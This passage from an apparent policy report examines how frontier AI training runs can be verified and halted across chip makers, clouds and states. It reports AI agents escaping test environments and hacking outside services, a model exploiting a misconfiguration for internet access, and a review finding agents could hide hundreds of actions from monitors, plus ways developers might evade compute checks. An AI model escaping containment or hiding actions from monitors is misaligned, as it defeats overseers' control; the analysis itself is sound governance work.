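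A developer might also construct a false transcript that passes the test. Researchers have already defeated early versions of the method. To counter this, Shavit suggests requiring the developer to generate the initial weights from a known formula and to submit hashes of the data and settings before training starts. Submitting hashes of the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors must examine the code, because a program could load stored results instead of calculating them.

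### Why a replay on other hardware gives different results

Replaying a training run does not reproduce the weights exactly, even when the developer is honest, so inspectors have to allow some difference. The margin must be wide enough for honest developers to pass but narrow enough to keep a dishonest one from hiding changes within it.

The margin has to be wider when a run is checked on different hardware. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) computed the dot product of two lists of four numbers, which is exactly 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020, but an Nvidia L40S returned 0, evidently because it lost the small terms when it added them to a much larger one.

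Software settings can make a chip repeat its results, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that they do not remove the differences in results between types of GPU. Chips with different numbers of computing units divide a calculation differently, and different cache sizes change the order in which the pieces finish. Two models trained on different types of GPU can be equally accurate overall and still give very different answers to individual questions.

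All these differences arise between one company's own chips. Chips from different companies also differ in their software and matrix instructions, which is why an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210 rarely produced bit-for-bit identical results.

Badash and colleagues show that inspectors may not need a margin of error for part of the calculation. They sent chosen numbers through Nvidia's matrix circuits to find out how the circuits add and round. Chips of the A100's generation add 16 products in two stages and keep 24 bits, whereas the H100's generation adds all 16 at once and keeps 25. Using these rules, a program on an ordinary processor matched every result in 100,000 random tests. An inspector who knows the GPU model could therefore check its matrix multiplications exactly without owning that GPU.

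The program is slow and covers only three generations of Nvidia chips. Badash and colleagues leave other makers, complete operations such as attention, and training across many chips to later work. Someone would have to repeat the analysis for TPUs, Trainium, AMD's GPUs and Ascend, and again for new generations, unless the makers published how their circuits add numbers.

For now, the most practical way to verify a run is to replay each part on the same type of chip, with the same software versions. Inspectors can buy Nvidia or AMD chips for a trusted cluster. For Trainium, Amazon would have to supply the chips or let inspectors secure part of one of its data centres. Checking a developer that uses four chip families would require trusted chips from all four. If a single training step used two families, inspectors would need both at once, or the developer would have to save each family's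 share of the gradient, about 2 terabytes per step for a trillion-weight model.

Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random variation between repeated runs was small compared with the traces of cheating. This is encouraging for replays on the same type of chip, but it does not show that inspectors could still detect cheating when replaying a run on another maker's chips, where the results would differ more.

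### What each maker's chips can prove

Inspectors would have less to replay if the chips signed a reliable record of their work. Existing chips offer parts of this. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved firmware. Confidential computing hides data in use from the computer's operator, and the chip provides an attestation of the software it runs.

| Maker | What exists | Whose agreement inspectors need |
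|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Confidential computing on data-centre GPUs; attestation in Fleet Intelligence for Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Nvidia and each cloud provider |
| Google | Confidential computing, in use or announced by 2025 | Google, as both designer and main operator |
| AMD | A promise to adopt the Caliptra security design | AMD and each cloud provider |
| Amazon | Trainium is not among the examples of confidential computing that Baker and colleagues give | Amazon, as both designer and operator |
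| Huawei | A research design, Ascend-CC | Huawei and, for a foreign inspector, probably the Chinese government |

*Ascend-CC* (2024) describes firmware and driver changes that would let Huawei's chips attest which model and task they are running. The keys stay in a security module on the chip, and PyTorch code would need almost no changes. This shows that the approach does not depend on Nvidia's hardware, but a foreign government would still have to trust keys and firmware that Huawei controls.

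Caliptra is the closest thing to a common basis for verifying different makes of chip. It is an open design for a root of trust, the small circuit that checks a chip's firmware before the chip starts. Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build it into their products. Amazon and Huawei were not among them. Because the design is public, outsiders can search it for back doors, but they would still have to check that the manufactured chip matches the design.

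An ordinary attestation is also not enough to verify a training run. It can confirm that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but a permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same firmware. Inspectors would need what Baker and colleagues call workload certificates, which are statements signed by the chip that particular code and data produced a particular model. A limited version exists as open-source software. A full version would also have to stop the developer from withholding certificates for work it wants to hide.

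Hardware-enabled mechanisms that count or limit operations are further from being ready. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely. Each maker would have to develop it for its own chips. If only the fast chips in the example had meters, inspectors would have no reading for 0.25 to 0.38 × 10²⁶ operations, at least two and a half times the EU's threshold.

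The security of such features is also doubtful. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in the circuits after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. These weaknesses are another reason not to rely on attestation alone in a treaty between rival states.

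Inspectors could also use a separate secure processor to monitor the AI chip's activity. Scher and Thiergart describe one that sits with the chip in a sealed box and disables the chip if anyone opens the box. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The same secure processor could work with several makes of chip, but engineers would probably have to adapt its connections and software to each.

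### Methods that do not need the chip maker's help

Power meters, network monitors and cloud records work with any make of chip, although inspectors often have to calibrate them for each.

Cloud records are available now, but a run split across several clouds can escape notice. If one provider rented out the fast chips in the example and another the slow ones, neither would record more than 0.73 × 10²⁶ operations, even at 45 per cent utilisation. Each would be below the threshold of 10²⁶, although the whole run was above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold. Both providers would reach a warning level of one-fifth even at 30 per cent utilisation, but a regulator would still have to recognise that the two warnings came from the same run.

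Inspectors can use a power meter to see that a cluster is busy without access to its code. To estimate the number of operations from the energy used, they need to know how many operations the chip does per unit of energy, which varies with number format, memory traffic and temperature. They would have to measure this on a reference chip of each family. They also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

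Adding other measurements helps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data on power, network traffic and chip activity. The result comes from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work. The software is also less accurate when a job is spread over several providers. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, it can raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind of job, it flags nine or ten real runs and about 50 other jobs.

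Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors brief access to the code. The inspectors would record a cluster's power use while confirming that it is only serving a finished model, and later watch for departures from that pattern. Each combination of model and chip family would need its own recording.

Network limits could be harder to get around, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions in text. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. If a group could send 1 gigabit a second and held a full copy of a trillion-weight model, it would need about nine hours to send the 4 terabytes of gradient data for one training step. The same link could carry tens of millions of text tokens a second.

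Inspectors could enforce such limits with ordinary network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But the limits would block legitimate work with images or video, and they fit some makes of chip better than others. Nvidia's and AMD's racks of 72 chips are already smaller than such a group, but Google's own links connect thousands of TPUs, so Google would have to divide its clusters.

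Inspectors can also use interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology and which Baker and colleagues consider the methods closest to being ready. These work best when many people know about a violation. A developer that trains on several makes of chip needs more engineers, and often help from several chip makers and cloud companies, so more people would know. A state could still keep a violation secret by punishing informants or choosing loyal staff, and it is hard to estimate how often this would succeed.

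### Accounting for the remaining computing power

The last check starts with the known clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the declared work ran very efficiently and therefore took little time. The remaining chip time could have gone into an undeclared run. In the example, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations at 45 per cent utilisation, and the developer declared 0.9 × 10²⁶. The declared work accounts for 81 per cent of the capacity and leaves about 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations unexplained, twice the EU's threshold.

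The developer may have done nothing wrong, since at 36.5 per cent utilisation the declared run would have kept every chip busy for the whole 25 days. To reduce the unexplained part to 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would have to show that average utilisation could not have exceeded 40.6 per cent. The most direct way is to do test runs of the declared software on each chip family. The developer might still have found a faster method and not declared it, so inspectors would also compare the real cluster's power use with that of the test runs.

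Unexplained capacity at several clouds adds up. Baker and colleagues warn that a small amount of capacity hidden in declared clusters and a small undeclared cluster could together amount to a large violation. They suggest setting a stricter limit for each check, such as half the overall limit.

Inspectors depend on chip registries, factory records and intelligence services to find undeclared clusters. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that spreading training over many sites weakens any check based on cluster size. Barnett expects states that do not trust chip monitoring to turn to more intrusive measures. They could demand to see every workload on each other's AI chips or, as a last resort, have the chips switched off under inspection.

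## How a training run can be stopped, and by whom

Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run still need someone who can stop it. The developer can do this, and so can the company that operates the data centre. A government can order either of them to stop it. Chip makers and their suppliers can only make it harder to keep the cluster running or to build the next one. The table lists these actors roughly from fastest to slowest.

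| Who acts | Means | Legal or contractual basis | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ends the job | Its own authority over the run | Minutes to about an hour |
| Data centre or cloud operator | Locks the account, disconnects the network or cuts the power | A suspension clause or a government order | Minutes once it decides, but months if it has to give notice |
| State | Orders the developer or operator to stop | Existing powers, such as export controls, or a new law | The same day under an existing power, months or years for a new law |
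| Chip maker | Withholds software updates, support and spare parts | Licences and support contracts | Months or years, as parts fail |
| Upstream suppliers | Stop delivering dies, memory, packaging or machines | Supply contracts or export controls | None of the installed chips stop; new ones run out after two to four months, or later if there are stocks |

The developer's delay comes from OpenAI's published procedure, and the same-day figure comes from a US order in June 2026. The other figures are rough estimates based on contracts and production times.

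### What each of them can do

A developer's engineers can end a run with a command. They lose only the work done since the last checkpoint and can resume from that checkpoint later.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

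A one-hour delay is only 0.03 per cent of a five-month run, so it hardly matters for enforcing a compute threshold, but it matters much more if the model is already breaking into other companies' computers.

A data-centre operator controls the power, the network and physical access, so it can stop a training run against the developer's will. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer at once for illegal use or a security threat, but large AI developers negotiate their own contracts. SpaceX can end most of its contract with Anthropic, but only with 90 days' notice. An operator without a clear right to cut off a customer would probably want a government order first, because it would risk a lawsuit and lost revenue.

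A chip maker has no comparable switch. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch, and a cluster can keep running on software already installed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists remote deactivation as a possible function of future chips, and gives two to five years as a realistic time to develop secure versions of such mechanisms. Owners of existing chips could refuse a firmware update that added remote deactivation.

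### Why cutting off chip supply does not stop training

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single training run was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, and this run would occupy less than 1 per cent of them. It later estimated that there were roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, of which the run would occupy half a per cent. A run ten times as large would occupy only 5 per cent of that stock for the same 146 days.

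Chip failures would not stop the run either. One supercomputing centre recorded a failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 180 in 146 days. Even at ten times that rate, it would have more than 98 per cent of its chips at the end, and the developer could replace the failed ones with chips from its other work.

Stopping chip deliveries limits later training runs. The world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a year without new chips would leave less than a third of what there would otherwise have been. A government can slow the growth of training a lot this way, but it can't directly stop a run that is already under way. It could still press a developer to stop one by threatening its future supply. Anthropic and OpenAI have planned years of expansion around chips that have not been made yet, and either might give up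 one run to secure them.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 both companies stopped some of their own training. They made these decisions themselves, after security failures.

OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored these jobs one by one.

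OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage, a model learns from rewards for its results. A second reason for slowing down was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

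In a narrower pause, Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping them, which puts the start of the pause around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, but this is probably a misprint for the 20th. OpenAI has since barred internet access during frontier training.

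Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, though OpenAI says it found no easy route that would also have hidden them from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by two evaluation organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The one-hour procedure never starts if the monitors miss an action. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

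These cases show that a developer can stop large-scale training within days and restart it within weeks. They are weaker evidence that developers would stop if a rival were about to overtake them. OpenAI chose which work to exempt and when to resume, and it announced the October restart three weeks after it happened.

### The order that switched off Anthropic's best models

The US government intervened directly in June 2026, but to restrict access to finished models, not to stop training. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

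Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the suspension covered Anthropic's website, its API and partner platforms such as Amazon's. The company's other models stayed available.

The legal basis was an export control rule that the Commerce Department imposed through this private letter. It required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use the models. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland call this the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then, and report doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all. The same power would fit a training run even less well, because a rule about foreigners'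 access would not obviously apply if American staff trained a model in the United States and shared it with nobody. To stop such a run, the government would probably need another legal power or the developer's consent.

The order followed a report from Amazon, Anthropic's supplier and rival, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It still complied, and trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

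The government can also secure a developer's cooperation without an order. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, though it warned that such oversight should not become permanent. Both companies depend on the government's goodwill in other matters, so an informal request to pause training might also work. A request is quicker than a new law, but the developer can refuse it, and outsiders may never learn exactly what the two sides agreed.

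### Several clouds and chip families

If Anthropic cooperates, the government can stop its training by sending an order to Anthropic alone. If it does not, the government has to order the companies that operate its compute to stop. Anthropic's large contracts involve at least six of these, plus the partners that run data centres for its direct leasing programme. To cut off software support and spare parts as well, the government would also have to order the seven companies behind Anthropic's four chip families to stop providing them. A single order to TSMC would affect all four families, but chips already installed would keep running.

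Officials would have to serve the orders on all the operators at the same time, because serving them one after another over several days would mostly just warn the developer. The training state of a trillion-weight model takes up about 16 terabytes. A developer that learned of the first order could copy that state over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in about 21 minutes and continue the run elsewhere.

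Suppose a developer has split the 146-day run equally among three clouds, and a regulator orders one of them to stop on day 50. The whole run halts, but the developer can restart from a checkpoint on the other two clouds, where the remaining 96 days of work take 144 days. The order delays the model by about seven weeks but does not prevent it. The delay is longer if the lost cloud used a different make of chip and the developer's software is not ready to move that part of the work. Multi-sourcing therefore protects a developer against a regulator's order in the same way as against a supplier's failure.

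A cloud company might also be unable to tell which of a customer's jobs belong to the forbidden run. It would then have to suspend the whole account, much as Anthropic had to block every user because it could not identify the foreign ones. Officials might hesitate to order this because it could cut off millions of people who use the developer's existing models. They could avoid the problem by requiring developers to register large runs in advance and list the accounts and sites involved.

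Some operators or data centres may also be in other countries. The US government has strong influence over American cloud companies and over anyone who wants more American chips, but it would need the local government's help to enter a data centre abroad. A Chinese developer using Huawei's chips in China is beyond the reach of a US order.

### A halt agreed between states

*An International Agreement*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the United States and China could halt frontier training everywhere. The halt is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The proposal says that superintelligence built before then would probably cause human extinction. Many experts consider this outcome much less likely, but governments with other reasons for a halt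 could also use the mechanism.

#### The threshold

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the run in the example above and less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Models that existed before the agreement could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training. The limits are low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of computation used to train it.

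Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show the inspectors the code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10²² operations in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in seven hours. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport, which would be too late to enforce the limit at a cluster this large, so it also requires continuous on-site monitoring. A violator would still need almost five months on the same cluster to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so it could not immediately produce a model beyond today's frontier, and other states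 would have that time to respond if they noticed the violation.

#### Monitored sites

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. They would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely.

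Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of this size would be of little use for breaking the ban. But as chips improve, smaller machines exceed the limit, and a single server with eight B200s already does.

Finding the chips would be the hardest part. According to the proposal, intelligence agencies should easily locate sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and could probably locate those with 10,000, but it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. The risk depends on how many chips escape detection, not on their share of the total. If governments found 99 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 200,000 could still complete the example run in 73 days, assuming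 their owner could link them well enough. Because a run can be split among small sites, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

#### New chips

Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory where monitors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips, and the United States and China could jointly cap the world's yearly output. Members of the agreement could normally sell chips to each other, but both the United States and China would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, because a country could build up its own production and then leave the agreement.

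Barnett considers newly made chips much easier to track than those already sold, as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. Most of the factories are in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party to an agreement. The proposal cites nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

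#### Switching the chips off

If the available methods could not show that a cluster was obeying the rules, its owner would have to power it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. This is the only part of the regime that doesn't require knowing what the chips compute, and it works equally well with every make of chip. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet.

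Cutting power to the chips is a last resort, because it also stops them from running existing models. Inspectors would have to stay, since the owner could otherwise switch the chips back on. Another option considered in the proposal is to destroy the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime.

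Powering off a cluster also leaves its checkpoints intact. Barnett argues that states could probably never prove to each other that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Stopping a run early is therefore much more useful than seizing the cluster once the model is finished.

#### How long a threshold would hold

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by 3-fold to 60-fold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At 3-fold, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in less than six years, and at 60-fold in about a year and a half. The proposal would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

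This is its most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to enforce, because researchers can work on ideas with few chips. Without it, the rest of the regime could delay dangerous models for only a few years. That might still be worthwhile for a government that wants time to prepare, but according to the proposal, decades may be necessary.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The proposal estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. It acknowledged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt.

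After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

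The channel and the dialogue resemble the first stage of the proposal's gradual version, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Neither limits training or gives one country's inspectors access to the other's data centres. One government could use such a channel to ask the other about a suspicious training run, but it would have no right to an answer and no way to have the run stopped.

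## How to decide where many suppliers are wanted and where few

Inspectors can count and halt AI chip production more easily when there are few factories, whereas chip buyers are safer when there are many. A government that subsidises a new foundry to help buyers, or restricts sales of chipmaking machines to help inspectors, may therefore harm the other group. The amount of harm depends on the stage of the supply chain.

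### The case for keeping production concentrated

Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset that should be actively preserved". Barnett asks governments to keep open the option of restricting AI training, which requires knowing where new chips go, but does not ask them to restrict training now.

The main argument is that diffusion is hard to undo. A government can always allow another factory later, but it would struggle to remove one from a country that refuses inspection. Barnett rates the loss of the ability to track new chips as "difficult" to reverse, and recommends acting early because nobody knows in advance how much diffusion would be too much.

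The minimum recommendation is that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept future verification. This would mainly affect China and any other country that might refuse inspectors, and would not obstruct TSMC's factories in Arizona or Japan.

Supporters of concentration can also reply that buyers can protect themselves without new suppliers by holding stocks or asking existing suppliers to build in more places. Stocks work well for inputs used in small amounts, such as gallium, of which the world produced only 909 tonnes in 2025, according to Akimitsu. They work badly for finished chips, because a year's supply at the rate of late 2025, about 17.5 million H100-equivalents, would cost almost $450 billion at Nvidia's price for an H100. While memory is scarce, stockpiling chips also leaves fewer for use. Adding TSMC sites makes supply safer but does not give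 buyers another seller.

### The case for more suppliers

The clearest danger of concentration is that one failure stops everything downstream. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), cited by Akimitsu, found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialised and hard to replace, as most inputs to AI chips are. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the semiconductor supply chain where one region has over 65 per cent of the world market. The concentration index by region is therefore above 4,225 at each point.

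Concentration also raises prices, and monopolies at successive stages raise them further, an effect economists call double marginalisation. Suppose a memory maker can produce the memory for one chip for $20, the chip designer has no other costs, and buyers want 100 chips minus one for every dollar of the price. A single company doing both jobs would earn most by charging $60 and selling 40 chips. If the memory maker and the designer are separate monopolists, the memory maker charges the designer $60, and the designer charges buyers $80 and sells only 20 chips. Competition among memory makers would bring the chip price back to $60, even if the designer remained a monopolist. Real companies avoid part of this loss by agreeing on quantities in long contracts. During a shortage, a new supplier lowers prices only if it adds capacity.

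Another objection, raised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that remote shutdown and location locks would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over infrastructure that other countries need. Established AI companies could use such controls to keep out rivals, and an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry. One proposal would require several governments to approve certain training runs jointly, but nobody has worked it out in detail. Supporters of concentration can answer that spreading the factories also spreads the ability to build dangerous systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects such systems soon, but it does little for a country that just wants reliable access to chips.

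Taiwan complicates the argument for both sides. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because it gives the United States a strong interest in Taiwan's security. Moving production abroad could weaken that protection, but it would also reduce the damage from a blockade. People who want international oversight also have reason to fear a conflict, since Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to end even basic diplomacy on AI.

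### If dangerous models need fewer chips

Some critics think control of chips will matter less, whoever makes them, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that compute governance could become ineffective if this progress continues. It also finds that only very tight limits on researchers' computing power would slow the progress dramatically.

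Developers can also reuse large models to avoid a compute threshold. For example, a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments keep focusing on compute because chips suit existing export control methods. That fit may explain the policy's appeal, but it does not show that compute is unimportant.

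*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden data centres would be the first control to fail as the necessary computation falls. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

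The table shows how soon a run that now needs 100,000 H100s could fit on smaller clusters, at the slowest and fastest rates of progress that Barnett cites. It assumes that the run takes the same time and uses the same chips.

| H100s needed | At 3-fold progress a year | At 60-fold progress a year | Visible to satellites if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months | Usually |
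| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 13 months | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 20 months | No |

Controls on production should last longer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a secret chip factory would be bigger and easier to find than the secret data centres it supplied, and they expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. But factory controls do nothing about chips that are already hidden. The paper estimates that perhaps a million existing chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. If a dangerous training run needed only 100 chips, a small fraction of those missing chips would be enough.

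Progress on this scale also weakens the case against new factories in general. A foundry takes four or five years to build. At 3-fold progress a year, the computation needed to train a model of today's ability would fall 81-fold to 243-fold in that time, so the run in the table would need only about 400 to 1,200 H100s. Existing chips could easily meet that need, whether or not the new foundry opened.

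*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that more efficient methods also improve the largest models. Companies with the most chips would therefore stay ahead, and they could use their models to develop defences against weaker models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise predicts that controls on compute will remain relevant for the foreseeable future, because training over slow connections changes where the chips can be but not how many a leading developer needs.

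The two sides disagree mainly about which models are dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, a concentrated supply chain can delay the spread of such models only for some years. If the greatest danger always comes from the most advanced models, and defences keep up with the rest, controlling new chips will stay useful for much longer.

### What one more supplier does at each stage

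| Stage | Resilience | Price | Oversight | Preferable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Protects against a design flaw or a refusal to sell | Large effect, given Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% | No new factory if the designer uses TSMC, but another type of chip to verify | Many |
| Software | Makes a second chip family usable | Makes it cheaper to leave Nvidia | No more chips to count | Many |
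| Cloud | Helps if the data centres are separate | Modest effect, since several companies compete | One more company to deal with | Several large ones |
| Foundry | Large gain if it is outside Taiwan | Gives designers an alternative to TSMC | More plants to inspect | Two or three |
| Packaging | Large gain, since TSMC does about 90% | Small effect on the cost of a chip | Can provide an independent record | Several |
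| Memory | Moderate gain, since three companies exist | Large effect if it adds capacity | More plants to inspect | Three or four |
| EUV machines | Large gain | Would give foundries a choice of seller | Would make it easier for more countries to build factories | One, with reserves of parts |

The numbers in the last column are judgements, and they assume that new plants would admit inspectors.

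Adding suppliers causes inspectors the least trouble in chip design. Each designer's chips need separate reference hardware for replaying training runs, but governments could reduce this burden by buying only chips with a common security design such as Caliptra. With better software for switching between chips, a developer could more easily restart a run after losing access to one cloud, which is a drawback for regulators.

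A second packaging company could help inspectors, because they could compare its records of the dies it received with TSMC's shipping records. When TSMC packages its own dies, it keeps both sets of records. Inspectors would still have to check the scrap.

In cloud computing, the size of each site matters more than the number of companies. If ten companies each own a data centre with 10,000 H100s, inspectors can probably find all ten. If a thousand owners have 100 each, the total is the same, but most sites look like ordinary buildings. Barnett therefore suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them remote access instead. This would make small developers depend on cloud companies that may compete with them. More big cloud companies would reduce that dependence without creating many small sites.

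The case for keeping few suppliers is strongest for EUV machines. Every factory that uses them needs ASML's engineers and spare parts, which gives the Dutch and US governments some influence over the factory for as long as it operates. A second maker in a country that refused inspection would end that influence. To reduce the risk of relying on one maker, foundries could hold more spare parts, and ASML could look for second sources for its mirrors and lasers.

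### New suppliers in states that accept inspection

Suppose a new plant has a tenth of the roughly 600,000 wafers of packaging capacity available in 2025, enough to package about 960,000 chips the size of a B200 each year. If inspectors could count its output to within 1 per cent, at most 9,600 chips a year could disappear unnoticed. If the host state kept inspectors out, all 960,000 could disappear unnoticed, and together they would have the computing power of about 2.2 million H100s. Access to the plant therefore matters far more to inspectors than whether the world has 20 such plants or 21.

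New factories in cooperative states are therefore a good compromise, and they are consistent with Barnett's minimum condition. But a state may later withdraw from inspection, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits equipment sales because of this danger. The state's continued dependence on ASML would limit the damage, so governments can accept more foundries at lower risk if they keep control of the equipment.

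They also have to guess which states would admit inspectors, because no international inspection of AI chip factories exists yet. An alliance with the United States is weak evidence that a state would admit them. A subsidy contract would be better evidence if it required the factory to keep auditable records of wafers, scrap and shipments, and to admit inspectors under a later agreement.

The compromise offers little to the countries it excludes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. If states that accept inspection refuse to sell equipment to China, they may hasten the growth of a Chinese industry that they cannot inspect. Offering China equipment in return for inspections might avoid this, but Washington would have to trust China not to end the inspections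 once it had the equipment.

### What governments are doing

| Stage | Main policies in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip design and software | The EU proposes support for designing AI chips. China limits imports of Nvidia's chips, which favours Huawei. |
| Cloud | The EU proposes more data centres and sovereignty rules. The United States restricts large rentals to Chinese companies. |
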